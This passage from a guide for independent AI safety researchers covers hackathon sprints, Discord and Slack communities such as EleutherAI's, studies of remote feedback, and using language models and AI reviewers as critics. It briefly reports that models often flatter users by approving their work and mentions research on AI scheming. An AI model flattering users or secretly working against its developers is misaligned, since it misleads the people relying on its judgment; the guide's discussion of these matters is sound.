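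Mentors may also have helped. Six speakers also mentored teams at the house, and Gelves believed that his was the only site with experts available all weekend. AI Safety México also had mentors available throughout, but it had six for 65 attendees, so each had more people to help. Bogotá's best technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams told Gelves they needed more help in person. Even so, technical work won one of the site's two prizes.

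Selection seems the most likely explanation. Gelves asked applicants which problem they wanted to work on and what they would try first, and he favored people who had already engaged with AI safety. The Mexican sites aimed at beginners, and 65 of the 106 people who registered turned up. Bogotá's participants were not experts either. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field. But they had to have a plan, which is especially valuable in a two-day project.

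Gelves claims that his question predicts the quality of a report better than credentials do. He can't know how the people he rejected would have done, but he could compare the judges' scores with the answers of those he accepted. His choice of judges may also have affected the scores. Many were Colombian or lived in Colombia, and any who scored local projects may have been quicker to see why the topics were important.

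### Money and organizer time

The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee and about $310 per report. Food made up nearly half the total. The Mexican sites cost about $35 per attendee, partly because universities and a state innovation center lent them venues. These figures exclude the prizes and central judging, which Apart covered, and the organizers' unpaid work.

If Gelves had been paid $20 an hour for that work and had spent 20 hours a week on it for six weeks, the cost would have risen from $104 to about $177 per participant. He concluded that organizer time, rather than talent or money, limited everything. He did the outreach, mentoring and follow-up around his job. AI agents built the website and drafted many of the messages, but they couldn't host the opening session. He handed that to an inexperienced volunteer, and it fell flat.

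He also failed to publish a list of participants and their ideas beforehand. One of the strongest participants dropped out partly because he couldn't tell who would be good to work with. Solo researchers can reduce this risk by finding a teammate before Friday.

### How often hackathon projects continue

A month after the event, Gelves reported that nine of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey were continuing their project or starting related work. Five more planned to once they had the resources. If nobody who skipped the survey was continuing, the share would be nine of 33, or 27%. The answers were also self-reported, soon after an event the respondents had enjoyed.

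In *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, Pe-Than and Nolte (2018) wrote that little was known about the longer-term effects of hackathons. They warned that people may find it hard to continue a project outside their normal work, and that keeping up momentum and enthusiasm is another challenge.

In *One-off Events?*, Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) examined code from 22,183 projects on Devpost, a site where hackathon teams post their work. They recorded when each version of a code file first appeared. About 86% of the versions were older than the event, 9.1% dated from the event itself, and only 5.3% came afterwards. The researchers concluded that most teams add little once the hackathon ends, which agrees with the 2020 study of project continuation by Nolte and colleagues.

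Measured in lines, however, more of the code was written after the events (14%) than during them (8%). A few projects that kept growing could explain both results.

Code from a hackathon can also be useful to people outside the team. Of the 581,579 files that teams created during the events, 28.8% later appeared as exact copies in other projects, mostly small ones. People can copy files from abandoned projects, so this figure doesn't show how many projects survived. Files were more likely to spread if the project had an open-source license, which is quick to add. For an alignment researcher, the equivalent is releasing a benchmark or dataset in a form others can use.

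Mahmoud and colleagues also surveyed 298 hackathon participants. Most were satisfied with the event but unlikely to continue, whether or not others had reused their code. Fewer than 3% of the people contacted for the research gave usable answers, so these respondents may not be typical. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) similarly warns that many participants don't want to continue or soon lose interest, and advises organizers to find and support those who want to continue.

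Apart's Studio does roughly that, and its two-week deadline comes while people still remember what they did. But most teams aren't invited, so they have to arrange the next meeting themselves.

Most of this evidence comes from software events, which many people attend to learn a tool or win a prize rather than to start a lasting project. A researcher who spends the weekend on a question they already care about has more reason to continue afterward.

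### Bringing an existing agenda

A sprint suits a researcher who can separate one small, uncertain step from a larger project. Suppose someone plans to spend three months studying how a model's refusals weaken when it acts as an agent. They could first use a weekend to test whether the effect appears in one small model. A negative result would save them much of the three months, and a positive one would give them a figure to show a funder or potential collaborator. If the rules allow it, they can choose the model and prepare the code beforehand, since most hackathon teams build largely on existing code.

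A weekend sprint is much less useful for work that needs weeks of thought. The software engineer who spent a year trying to define "optimization" could have written eight pages in a weekend, but would probably have received another "huh, neat" from the judges. The topic can also be a poor fit. Someone studying the theory of agents gains little from a weekend on DNA screening, and attending every month could easily become a way to avoid their main project.

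The other reason to go is to try out a collaborator. Two days are enough to learn whether someone does what they promised, explains their code and stays pleasant when an experiment fails. In Bogotá, eight of the nine people who answered a question about future collaboration planned to keep working with someone they had met. A researcher who finds a good collaborator should agree on a date for the next call before the weekend ends.

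## Discord and Slack communities

Discord servers and Slack workspaces give people who keep working together after a sprint somewhere to talk between calls. They are open all year and usually free to join. They require less of their members than the other four arrangements do, since members can post at any hour and leave without telling anyone. For the same reason, they provide almost no structure, and nobody will notice if a silent member has done no work. A solo researcher can still find a quick answer or a collaborator there, and members of one Discord server produced research on the scale of a laboratory.

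### What members have in common

On 30 March 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory on AISafety.com listed 43 communities that use Discord or Slack and that it did not label as local. They differ most in what brings their members together.

| What members share | Example | Rating | What a solo researcher might get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool or codebase | Open Source Mech Interp Slack | not listed | Help with a technical problem |
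| A course | ARENA Slack | not listed | Help with exercises, a study partner |
| A course | BlueDot Impact Community (invite only) | very active | Contact with people who took the same course |
| A research subject | Mech Interp Discord | very active | A small project to join, a reading group |
| A research project | Aether | active | Contact with a group studying how to monitor models' reasoning |
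| A general interest | AI Alignment Slack | very active | Announcements, referrals to other groups |

The first Slack in the table formed around TransformerLens, a programming library for examining the internal activity of language models. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week course in the engineering skills needed for AI safety research, and anyone can use its published material.

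The ratings are only a rough guide because the directory gives no method for them. "Very active" could mean 20 messages a day or 2,000. Bryce Robertson, who works on AISafety.com, has written that lists like this usually go out of date and that his team's upkeep was largely ad hoc until recently. A newcomer can check a server in five minutes by looking at the dates of the last ten questions and counting how many got a reply.

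### From a question to an answer

Suppose a researcher loads a new open model into TransformerLens and its outputs don't match the original model's. According to a 2024 copy of the library's instructions on ecosyste.ms, users should search the existing GitHub issues and open a new one if nobody has reported the problem, but use Slack for longer discussions, such as how to support an important new use. The researcher finds no matching issue but suspects their own mistake, so they ask on Slack.

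A question in a busy general channel may go unseen because 50 newer messages push it off the screen before anyone who could help wakes up. Separate channels reduce this risk. In an earlier online version of its course, ARENA gave participants one channel for questions that anyone could answer, another for mistakes in the material, and a third for requesting a teaching assistant. The third is the most valuable because it is somebody's job to answer the requests.

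Many people may also see the question without being able to answer it. If *n* people read a question and each has an independent probability *p* of knowing the answer and bothering to write it, the chance of at least one reply is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 200 people in a general group read a question and each has a 0.5% chance of answering, the chance of at least one answer is 63%. In a group of 20 people who all use the same library, each might have a 5% chance of answering, which gives 64%. If those 20 people had nothing in common and each had a 0.5% chance, the group's chance would be only 10%. These probabilities are invented, and real readers don't act independently, since each may assume that someone else will reply. But the example shows how a shared tool can make up for a tenfold difference in group size.

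Community members who share a tool can help each other most with questions about that tool. Someone who uses TransformerLens every day can probably spot a wrongly loaded model, but may not know whether the experiment is worth running.

A good answer can be lost if the helper sends it in a private message or the chat platform hides old messages. When another user asks the same question six months later, the person who knew the answer may have left. The researcher can keep the answer available by copying it into a GitHub issue, where search engines will find it. This takes ten minutes and also gives the maintainers a record of a problem they may want to fix.

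### Testing the common-object theory

McDougall concluded that a group needs a single focus and gave the TransformerLens and ARENA workspaces as his two examples. He gave no figures for them, and nobody else seems to have published their membership or message counts. The AISafety.com directory has no ratings for them.

More than 500 public code repositories depend on the TransformerLens library, according to a supporter's comment on *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a Manifund appeal for money to keep the library going. The supporter added that its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, volunteered to answer questions on Slack. Meyer later needed to step back. According to the announcement of TransformerLens 3.0, a contributor took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and was pleased with the contributions that followed. The library therefore survived the partial loss of its most important volunteer,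 the kind of loss that ended many smaller groups.

The Slack also brings together people who want more than technical help. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, a resource page from about 2023, lists it under "Research Collaborators".

ARENA instead renews its community by bringing in new classes. Its seventh round ran in London from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and it has since announced an eighth. ARENA also describes its Slack as support for people who study the material on their own. In *Starting AI Safety Study Group to do ARENA Curriculum*, one such learner invited others to work through the curriculum together online, for accountability and help when stuck. The curriculum sets the group's weekly work, which McDougall's members each had to decide for themselves.

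General-purpose groups are a problem for the theory, however. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, AISafety.com's home page, describes the AI Alignment Slack as the largest real-time community in the field, with thousands of members. The directory rates it very active, even though its channels range from particular research fields to local groups. A workspace that large can probably survive without a common object because enough newcomers arrive to replace those who leave. It may also contain smaller groups that do have a common object.

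A shared purpose doesn't guarantee that a community will survive, either. Nine of the 43 chat communities in the directory (21%) are inactive. One served entrants to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest, and another served people working on a bounty for a dataset of stories annotated with thoughts. Both had a very specific purpose, which they lost when the contest or bounty ended. A third was for discussing shard theory, a hypothesis about how human values form.

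The 16 very active communities include the servers of three YouTube channels, two hackathon series (one of them Apart's), and BlueDot's courses. Each of these regularly gives members something new to talk about, so a supply of new material seems to matter more than a common object, although a maintained library or a repeating course provides both. The directory isn't enough to prove this, because it probably leaves out many groups that died early, and because a lively community may be what keeps a course or library going.

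A solo researcher can judge a server by whether members will have a reason to return next month. A server for a single paper or contest may be excellent for six weeks and then go quiet, so members who want to stay in touch should exchange contact details while it is still active.

### A server for people without a project

The Mech Interp Discord began with a shortage of places at AI Safety Camp. *Creating a Discord server for mechanistic interpretability* reports that 46 applicants had made one interpretability project their first choice, and that the camp had too few project proposals for everyone. Interpretability seemed to offer many small problems suited to people with basic programming skills. The founder opened the server so that people could form their own teams, and offered to lead the first project.

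A commenter asked why the people behind the new server didn't use the one run by EleutherAI, an open research group, which already had busy interpretability channels and more than 22,000 members. People involved in the new server answered that EleutherAI's was good for following the field, but that beginners' questions were not welcome there and it was not good for organizing small projects, which they thought needed a smaller and more dedicated group. They would count the new server as a success if it led to a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, even if it then became inactive.

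It seems to have lasted longer than they expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group* describes a weekly reading group that members later started. The group had run for 22 weeks when its organizers invited others to join. Each week the organizers shortlisted four or five papers, let members vote, and sometimes invited an author to answer questions. In March 2026 the directory rated the server very active and mentioned regular project check-ins and reading groups. There is no record of how many projects the members have finished.

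### A laboratory on Discord

EleutherAI is the strongest example of a chat server community doing the work of a research laboratory. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI kept under its own control. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Within two years, the group had released an 800-gigabyte collection of training text called the Pile, a widely used toolkit for testing language models, and GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest publicly available English language model.

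*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley et al., 2022), a retrospective by five members of the research group, describes how the group's Discord server worked. Anyone could join, and nobody decided who was a member. Almost all discussion was in public text channels, some for general conversation and others for particular projects. Members could therefore read months of a project's history, including its failed experiments, before offering to help.

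A project usually followed these steps:

1. A new paper, or a question left over from an earlier project, gave a member an idea.
2. The member ran the first experiments alone and posted about them.
3. If others were interested, the member recruited volunteers from among them.
4. Once the group had a clear plan, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing power, which came from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave.
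5. The project might get its own channel, where other members could follow it and offer help.
6. EleutherAI announced the finished work to the whole server.

This sequence solves a problem for many solo researchers, who can't get collaborators without a convincing result and can't get the result without collaborators or computing power. At EleutherAI, the first experiment could be small, and potential collaborators had already watched it happen. The volunteers who did the work became the natural coauthors. Phang and colleagues report anecdotally that a few people with little background in computer science became core contributors or project leaders within weeks, but don't say how many tried.

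Working in public also gave members early feedback from people studying similar problems elsewhere, and the informal tone made it easier to admit that something hadn't worked. Phang and colleagues compare this with open-source software, where many readers find errors that one programmer misses. The comparison is more convincing for code than for theory, because a stranger can run a program and report that it crashes, but has to understand a research agenda before finding a flaw in it.

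The weak point was volunteers' commitment. They lost interest, delivered work late or not at all, and delayed everyone who depended on them. Phang and colleagues think EleutherAI was fortunate to have very motivated members and famous projects that attracted more. A solo researcher who opens a server for an obscure question can set up the same channels but won't have famous projects to attract volunteers.

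Working in public had two other drawbacks. Better-funded groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first, without credit. EleutherAI sometimes cited its own tweets to show that it had the idea first, and decided that openness was worth losing some credit. Members could also discuss dangerous findings in public before anyone had considered the risk, which was a particular worry for a group interested in alignment. A solo researcher can avoid both problems by sharing a sensitive result privately first, but will then get fewer comments on it.

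### From volunteers to staff

EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. Its announcement, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, explains that many core members had left for jobs or to start their own organizations. Leahy and Black, for example, had founded the alignment company Conjecture. The biggest obstacle was that most contributors could not continue advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. The institute let more than 20 regular contributors do research full time.

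For two and a half years, EleutherAI's Discord server gave its members colleagues, criticism and computing power, but not salaries. The most productive members were the most likely to get job offers elsewhere, so the community's success made it harder to keep them. EleutherAI kept the server open and added paid positions.

EleutherAI still works mainly through public channels in 2026. According to its website, it has 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it says there is little distinction between them on the server. Volunteers can still talk to the staff every day. But the server is for research-level discussion, and EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe", so it suits experienced solo researchers better than beginners.

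Beginners now have their own program, the Summer of Open AI Research, which is short, online and mentored. Members set it up after a conversation in the server's off-topic channel because so many inexperienced people were arriving and offering to help. EleutherAI reports in its retrospective that the first edition, in August 2025, had no budget. The organizers expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end. At least four teams had papers accepted at workshops, and these were the first publications for most of the participants involved.

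The 70% retention rate is useful because other remote programs rarely publish one. It comes from a program that lasted a few weeks, and the organizers expected to keep fewer people in the next edition. A three-month camp would probably lose more.

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists projects that take 6 to 30 hours a week, with teams of one to ten people. Participants work on a mentor's question, so the program suits someone who wants a first result and a reference more than someone with their own research agenda. The 2026 edition lasted five weeks, and its applications have closed.

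Joining a project informally may be getting harder. Open-source projects often label easy tasks as "good first issues" for newcomers. *On open science research labs on Discord and getting more* suggests that AI coding assistants have raised the skill these tasks require, so a newcomer may need to study the code for a week or two before starting. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense, because a maintainer can now give the simplest tasks to an AI model. Testing a result on another model, or documenting why something failed, may be a better first contribution than fixing a small bug.

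### Slack or Discord

In 2022, McDougall's members argued about which chat platform to use. One critic called Slack hostile to open communities because it hid messages after three months unless the group paid $8.75 per user per month. A year at that price would cost $2,100 for 20 members and $21,000 for 200, the latter being several months of a solo researcher's income.

McDougall preferred Slack's formatting and its threads, which group the replies to a message. He thought Discord lacked threads, but another commenter pointed out that it had recently added them. He offered to pay for Slack himself if necessary, and the members voted to stay on it.

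The case for Slack has weakened since then. In August 2024, Slack began permanently deleting messages and files more than a year old from free workspaces, where previously it had only hidden them. A group that later found money for a paid plan could no longer recover its early discussions. Slack changed its free terms twice between 2022 and 2024, so it is worth checking the current ones before choosing.

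The 90 days of message history on Slack's free plan is short for research. Someone who gets a good explanation in the first month of a six-month grant can't look it up in the fifth, when they are writing the paper. Newcomers also can't catch up by reading how the group reached its present view, as people did at EleutherAI. A free Discord server keeps its full history. Its organizers can also create an invitation link that never expires, so McDougall would not have had to keep repairing his.

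Slack still makes sense for a small team that works together every day, especially if the members already use it at work and keep their decisions in a shared document. It also suits a course whose participants need help for five weeks and little afterwards.

Whether a community lasts doesn't seem to depend on its platform. Of the 43 chat communities in the AISafety.com directory, 2 of the 11 on Slack are inactive (18%), as are 7 of the 32 on Discord (22%). Five of the Slack groups (45%) and 11 of the Discord servers (34%) are very active. With so few groups, these differences mean little. Search engines don't normally index either platform, so anything strangers should find belongs on GitHub, a forum or a website.

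### Members who mostly read

Most people in online communities rarely write anything. In 2006 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized a rule of thumb that 90% of members only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% produce most of the content. Trevor van Mierlo tested it in 2014 on four online health communities and found that the most active 1% wrote about three-quarters of the posts. The share of members who never post varies by type of group. Blair Nonnecke and Jenny Preece studied email discussion lists in 2000 and found that about 46% of subscribers to health lists never posted during the study, compared with 82% on software support lists.

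A TransformerLens or ARENA workspace is more like a software discussion list than a health discussion list. People arrive with a problem, find that someone has already solved it, and leave without posting.

EleutherAI's figures fit the same pattern. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* (2026) reports more than 200 monthly active members. If the server still has at least the 22,000 members the commenter counted in about 2023, roughly 1% or fewer are active in a given month. However, the two numbers are years apart, EleutherAI doesn't define "active", and the total includes everyone who joined and forgot about it. Being online also doesn't mean taking part. In June 2026, Discord's *Artificial Intelligence* page, for a large general server, showed 2,635 of 27,334 members (10%) online, and most of them were probably not writing.

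It is normal for newcomers to mostly read, and EleutherAI's hosts ask them to. Phang and colleagues say that many members never join a project but still answer questions and share what they know. By reading for a few weeks, newcomers can learn which questions get answers and who answers them. But members who stay silent get no feedback on their own work, and after a year they have no one who can write them a reference.

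The same inequality makes it fairly easy to become known. In a server with 200 active members, someone who posts one careful result every two weeks soon becomes more visible than thousands of less active members. A good first post describes what the person tried, expected and found, with a plot or a few lines of code. Answering a question is an even easier way to start, since a newcomer who has just solved an installation problem may explain it better than an expert who solved it years ago.

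A Discord or Slack community is fragile if two or three people write most of the answers. The group can lose most of its knowledge when they find jobs, even though the member count doesn't change. Before relying on a server for a long project, a solo researcher should check how many different people have answered questions in the past month.

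## Getting informed criticism at a distance

A useful critic has to know the subject, see the work while the author can still change it, and have an incentive to say when it is wrong. Regulars on a Discord server are usually better at fixing an experiment than at judging whether it was worth running.

Explaining an objection takes a lot of work and can cause offence. A coauthor does it anyway because the mistake would appear under their name too, but a stranger who finds a draft hopeless can stop reading and say nothing.

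| Critic | Knows the subject? | Sees the work early? | Has a reason to object? | How fast and how often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teammate | Often no better than the author | Yes, from the first week | Yes, if they share the credit | Within days, for about three months |
| Project lead | Usually better than the members | Yes | Yes, it is the lead's project | Weekly, for about three months |
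| Sprint judge | Varies | No, only the finished report | Some, since judges rank the entries | Once, within days |
| Forum reader | Anything from novice to expert | Only what the author posts | Little, and silence is easier | Within hours, or never |
| Language model | Broadly but unevenly | Yes, at any stage | None, so the prompt matters a lot | Within minutes, without limit |

A lead who meets each member every week, as Demski did at AI Safety Camp, comes closest to satisfying all three requirements. But the lead has no such person and has to rely for criticism on teammates who usually know less.

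How often a critic meets with the author can matter as much as the critic's expertise. If a critic has a chance *p* of noticing a serious flaw at each meeting, finding it takes an average of 1/*p* meetings. An expert with a 30% chance needs an average of 3.3 meetings, which takes about three weeks with weekly meetings but more than three months with monthly ones. A peer with a 10% chance who reads the work every week finds the flaw after ten weeks on average, sooner than the monthly expert. This comparison applies only to flaws the peer can recognize.

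### Software engineers near and far from their teammates

Working at a distance could make criticism rarer even among people paid to give it. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, tested this at a large online retailer, where engineers must have colleagues review their code before it goes live. These written reviews record who criticized whose work.

Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's teams sat together in one headquarters building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Where a team sat often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby when someone new joined. Then the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home. The researchers estimated the effect of distance as

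effect = change in comments for teams in one building − change in comments for split teams

The subtraction removes anything the pandemic did equally to both kinds of team. The data cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments.

While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments per program than engineers on split teams, about ten compared with eight. When the offices closed, the number they received fell by 1.47 more per program than it did for engineers on split teams, a relative drop of 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team showed no such difference, which suggests that losing nearby teammates caused the drop. The drop was slightly larger, at 21–23%, for comments that outside engineers would rate as helpful, well reasoned, actionable or likely to change the code, as predicted by a classifier.

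Engineers who sat together both talked and wrote more than those who sat apart, and they asked 48% more follow-up questions in their online reviews. Engineers a ten-minute walk apart exchanged no more feedback than those on teams spread across the country. Having even one teammate in another building reduced comments between those who still sat together by 14.5%, probably because the whole team then held its meetings by video.

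New hires and younger engineers, who had the most to learn, received more comments when they sat with their teams. The effect was especially large for women, who asked fewer colleagues for feedback when they couldn't do it in person. Engineers who were neither young nor new to the company showed no detectable effect. The feedback also seems to have taught people something, since engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic wrote better code during the closures, when everyone was getting similar amounts of feedback.

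This took up senior engineers' time. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those on split teams. Engineers at the company typically wrote about two a month. The difference disappeared once the offices closed. One senior engineer who saw the results had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

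### Remote teams and new ideas

Code review mostly catches mistakes in work that someone has already decided to do. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) looked at whether distance also affects the ideas themselves. They compared teams in one city with teams spread across two or more, using about 20 million research papers and 4 million patents.

Their measure, the disruption score, depends on how later work cites a paper:

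*D* = share of later papers that cite only the paper − share that cite both the paper and its references

Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, its references or both. If 30 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only the references, *D* is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A positive score means the paper has tended to replace the work it built on. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero because later researchers usually cite it together with earlier work.

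As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometers, the share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of patents fell from 67% to 55%. Most of this decline reflects differences in who works remotely and what they work on. After the researchers controlled for factors including field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the shares fell only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents. Papers by distant teams received more citations in their first five years, so they were not worse by every measure.

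The division of work changed more. Lin and colleagues tracked the same scientists as they moved between the two kinds of team, using papers in four journals that publish statements of who did what.

| Task | Share taking part on-site | Share taking part remotely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyzing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

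Remote scientists did about as much experimental work as on-site scientists but were less involved in conceiving the research, especially when junior scientists worked with famous ones. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations. In on-site teams, the citation gap made almost no difference, though this may be partly because students usually work near their supervisors.

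### What carries over to volunteer teams

Both studies compare distant colleagues with nearby ones, but a solo researcher is usually choosing between distant colleagues and none. For that researcher, the eight comments per program that split teams received matter more than the two they missed. They got those eight because the company didn't let anyone release unreviewed code. A volunteer team can likewise agree that nobody posts a result until another member has rerun the code or read the draft.

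The finding about asking for help probably applies here too. A beginner who would happily ask someone at the next desk may not want to interrupt a stranger on Slack. The lead can make asking easier by having each member show something unfinished every week. The harm done by a single distant teammate matters less here, because a fully remote team has no in-person meetings to lose.

The burden on senior people is likely to be worse in a volunteer team. The retailer paid its engineers for the time they spent reviewing and could hope to keep the people they trained, but a volunteer project lead reviews without pay and can't expect trainees to stay.

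The 3–4% penalty for remote papers and patents is weak evidence about a team of part-time newcomers, because Lin and colleagues studied only teams that finished something. The division of work is more relevant. AI Safety Camp members join too late to help form the plan, so a lead who wants criticism of the idea could spend the first week asking everyone to argue against it, before assigning any tasks.

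### Peers who share the same mistakes

A weekly peer group seems a good substitute for an expert only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that half of a newcomer's errors come from something the whole group misunderstands, and that each reader independently catches 80% of the rest. One reader then catches 40% of all the errors and two catch 48%, but even 20 readers can't catch more than 50%. The real proportions are unknown, but people who learned the field from the same course and forum probably share some misunderstandings, so a first reader from outside the group may help more than a fifth reader from within it.

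Some researchers make a similar complaint about the alignment community as a whole. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, are frustrated by interpretability newcomers who ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Another group compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They warned that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behavior.

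David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some established academics see the site's members as very confident and badly informed. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, a newcomer must win the trust of existing members, and having a job in alignment is not enough. This rule keeps out a lot of poor work, but it also gives ambitious newcomers a reason not to attack what the members believe.

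On the other side of the dispute, Wentworth argues for newcomers with fresh framings, and the field's history supports him. According to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, so early researchers had to work without their approval. Lin and colleagues also cite research finding that solo authors and small teams produce more disruptive work than large teams. But that finding leaves out people whose unusual ideas were wrong and never became papers.

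Wentworth's argument is about who should choose the questions, while the complaints are mostly about how well people answer them. So a solo researcher can work on a question that established laboratories neglect and still ask an academic in natural language processing whether the method already exists. According to Krueger, one reason alignment researchers outside academia give for not publishing at conferences is "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A solo researcher can't say that, so they have more to gain from outside reviewers.

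Conference review is a slow way to get informed criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is half of a six-month grant. The decisions are also unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An author should therefore take a reviewer's specific objection more seriously than the decision.

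### Language models as critics

A researcher can have a language model review a draft at any hour, and repeatedly, for almost no money. Models can also draw on some background in most subjects. But honest objections are hard to get, because a model often gives approval when the user seems to want it.

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a LessWrong user called eggsyntax warned about people who develop a theory in long conversations with a model and come to believe it is a major discovery. Typical signs are that the person has never published in the field, that the theory has a lot of new terminology, and that the experts they contact don't reply. Unfortunately, the first and last of these also describe many competent solo researchers, so they can't tell from the signs alone whether they have fooled themselves. The post proposes three checks:

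1. Give the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalization turned off. The prompt should ask whether the work is valid, new and mathematically correct, without revealing whose it is. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take a bad review back to the original model to be talked out of it.
2. Turn the idea into a specific, measurable prediction, publicly register the prediction and the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.
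3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask people for feedback.

In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner objected that the second check sets an unrealistic standard, because researchers also do science when they explain existing results or build equipment, without a hypothesis or experiment of their own. He would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The reply was that Steiner was mostly right, but that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse.

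Steiner's version is more practical for alignment theory. The software engineer who spent a year on the meaning of "optimization" would have struggled to register a numerical prediction, but could have asked which existing definitions the new one improved on and who would use it. Another commenter had found that asking about related work was one of the most productive uses of a model. The answers are also easy to check by looking up whether the papers exist.

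### How good are model-written reviews?

Authors generally like AI reviews of their papers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a 2026 literature survey, describes an earlier study in which 308 researchers received model-written feedback on their own papers and found it valuable. In 2026 the AI conference AAAI gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organizers, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, focus and suggestions for research, among other criteria. The AAAI survey was optional, and an author can appreciate a detailed review that misses the main problem.

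Comparisons with human reviewers are less favorable to LLMs. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with the human reviewers of 300 submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. Models and humans both often criticized the experimental evidence, theory, clarity and originality. The models more often criticized missing comparisons with other methods, while humans paid more attention to computing costs. The models also used a narrower range of scores, and two of them rated the papers chosen for talks, usually a conference's strongest, lower than the human reviewers did.

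An AI reviewer's approval may also have little to do with the research, which is a more serious problem for someone who revises a paper until a model approves. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes work by Baumann and colleagues on 75,800 reviews of ICLR submissions. On a sample of 60 papers, an automated rewrite that mostly changed the style and added no experiments raised the scores from AI reviewers. They also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, so someone who asks three models for criticism may find that all three miss the same error.

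Asking a human reviewer doesn't always avoid the problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI in their reviews. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited use, but reviewers must disclose it and supply the assessment they wrote themselves.

### LessWrong's rules on AI writing

Many solo researchers look for human critics on LessWrong, so its rules on AI writing affect whose work gets read. In 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to write with a model's help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. They were supposed to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. The policy barred first-time writers from including AI text.

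The moderators replaced these rules in 2026 and admitted that they had enforced them very inconsistently on existing users. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing, even from established users. Authors can still use a model for light editing, or to find facts and develop arguments that they then put in their own words.

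The moderators' main reason for the rules is that readers want to know what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so sure of a claim, learning that a model added it doesn't help. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rules treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it, and edits the result. The moderators answered that this was acceptable as long as the model's editing was light.

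New users have less room to experiment, since a first post made mostly of AI text is unlikely to be accepted. They can still have a model criticize a draft and then write the corrections themselves. One commenter on the 2025 policy asked a model what a researcher who works on current AI systems would think of a draft, and reported that the post was "now much better and remains unpublished". Deciding not to publish a weak post is also a good use of feedback, since it leaves human readers more time for a better one.

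### Whether hands or judgment are scarcer

Kirgis and colleagues went further and tested whether AI agents could do the whole project. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was designed to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model usage credit, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

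The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded no such signal could work after a few had failed.

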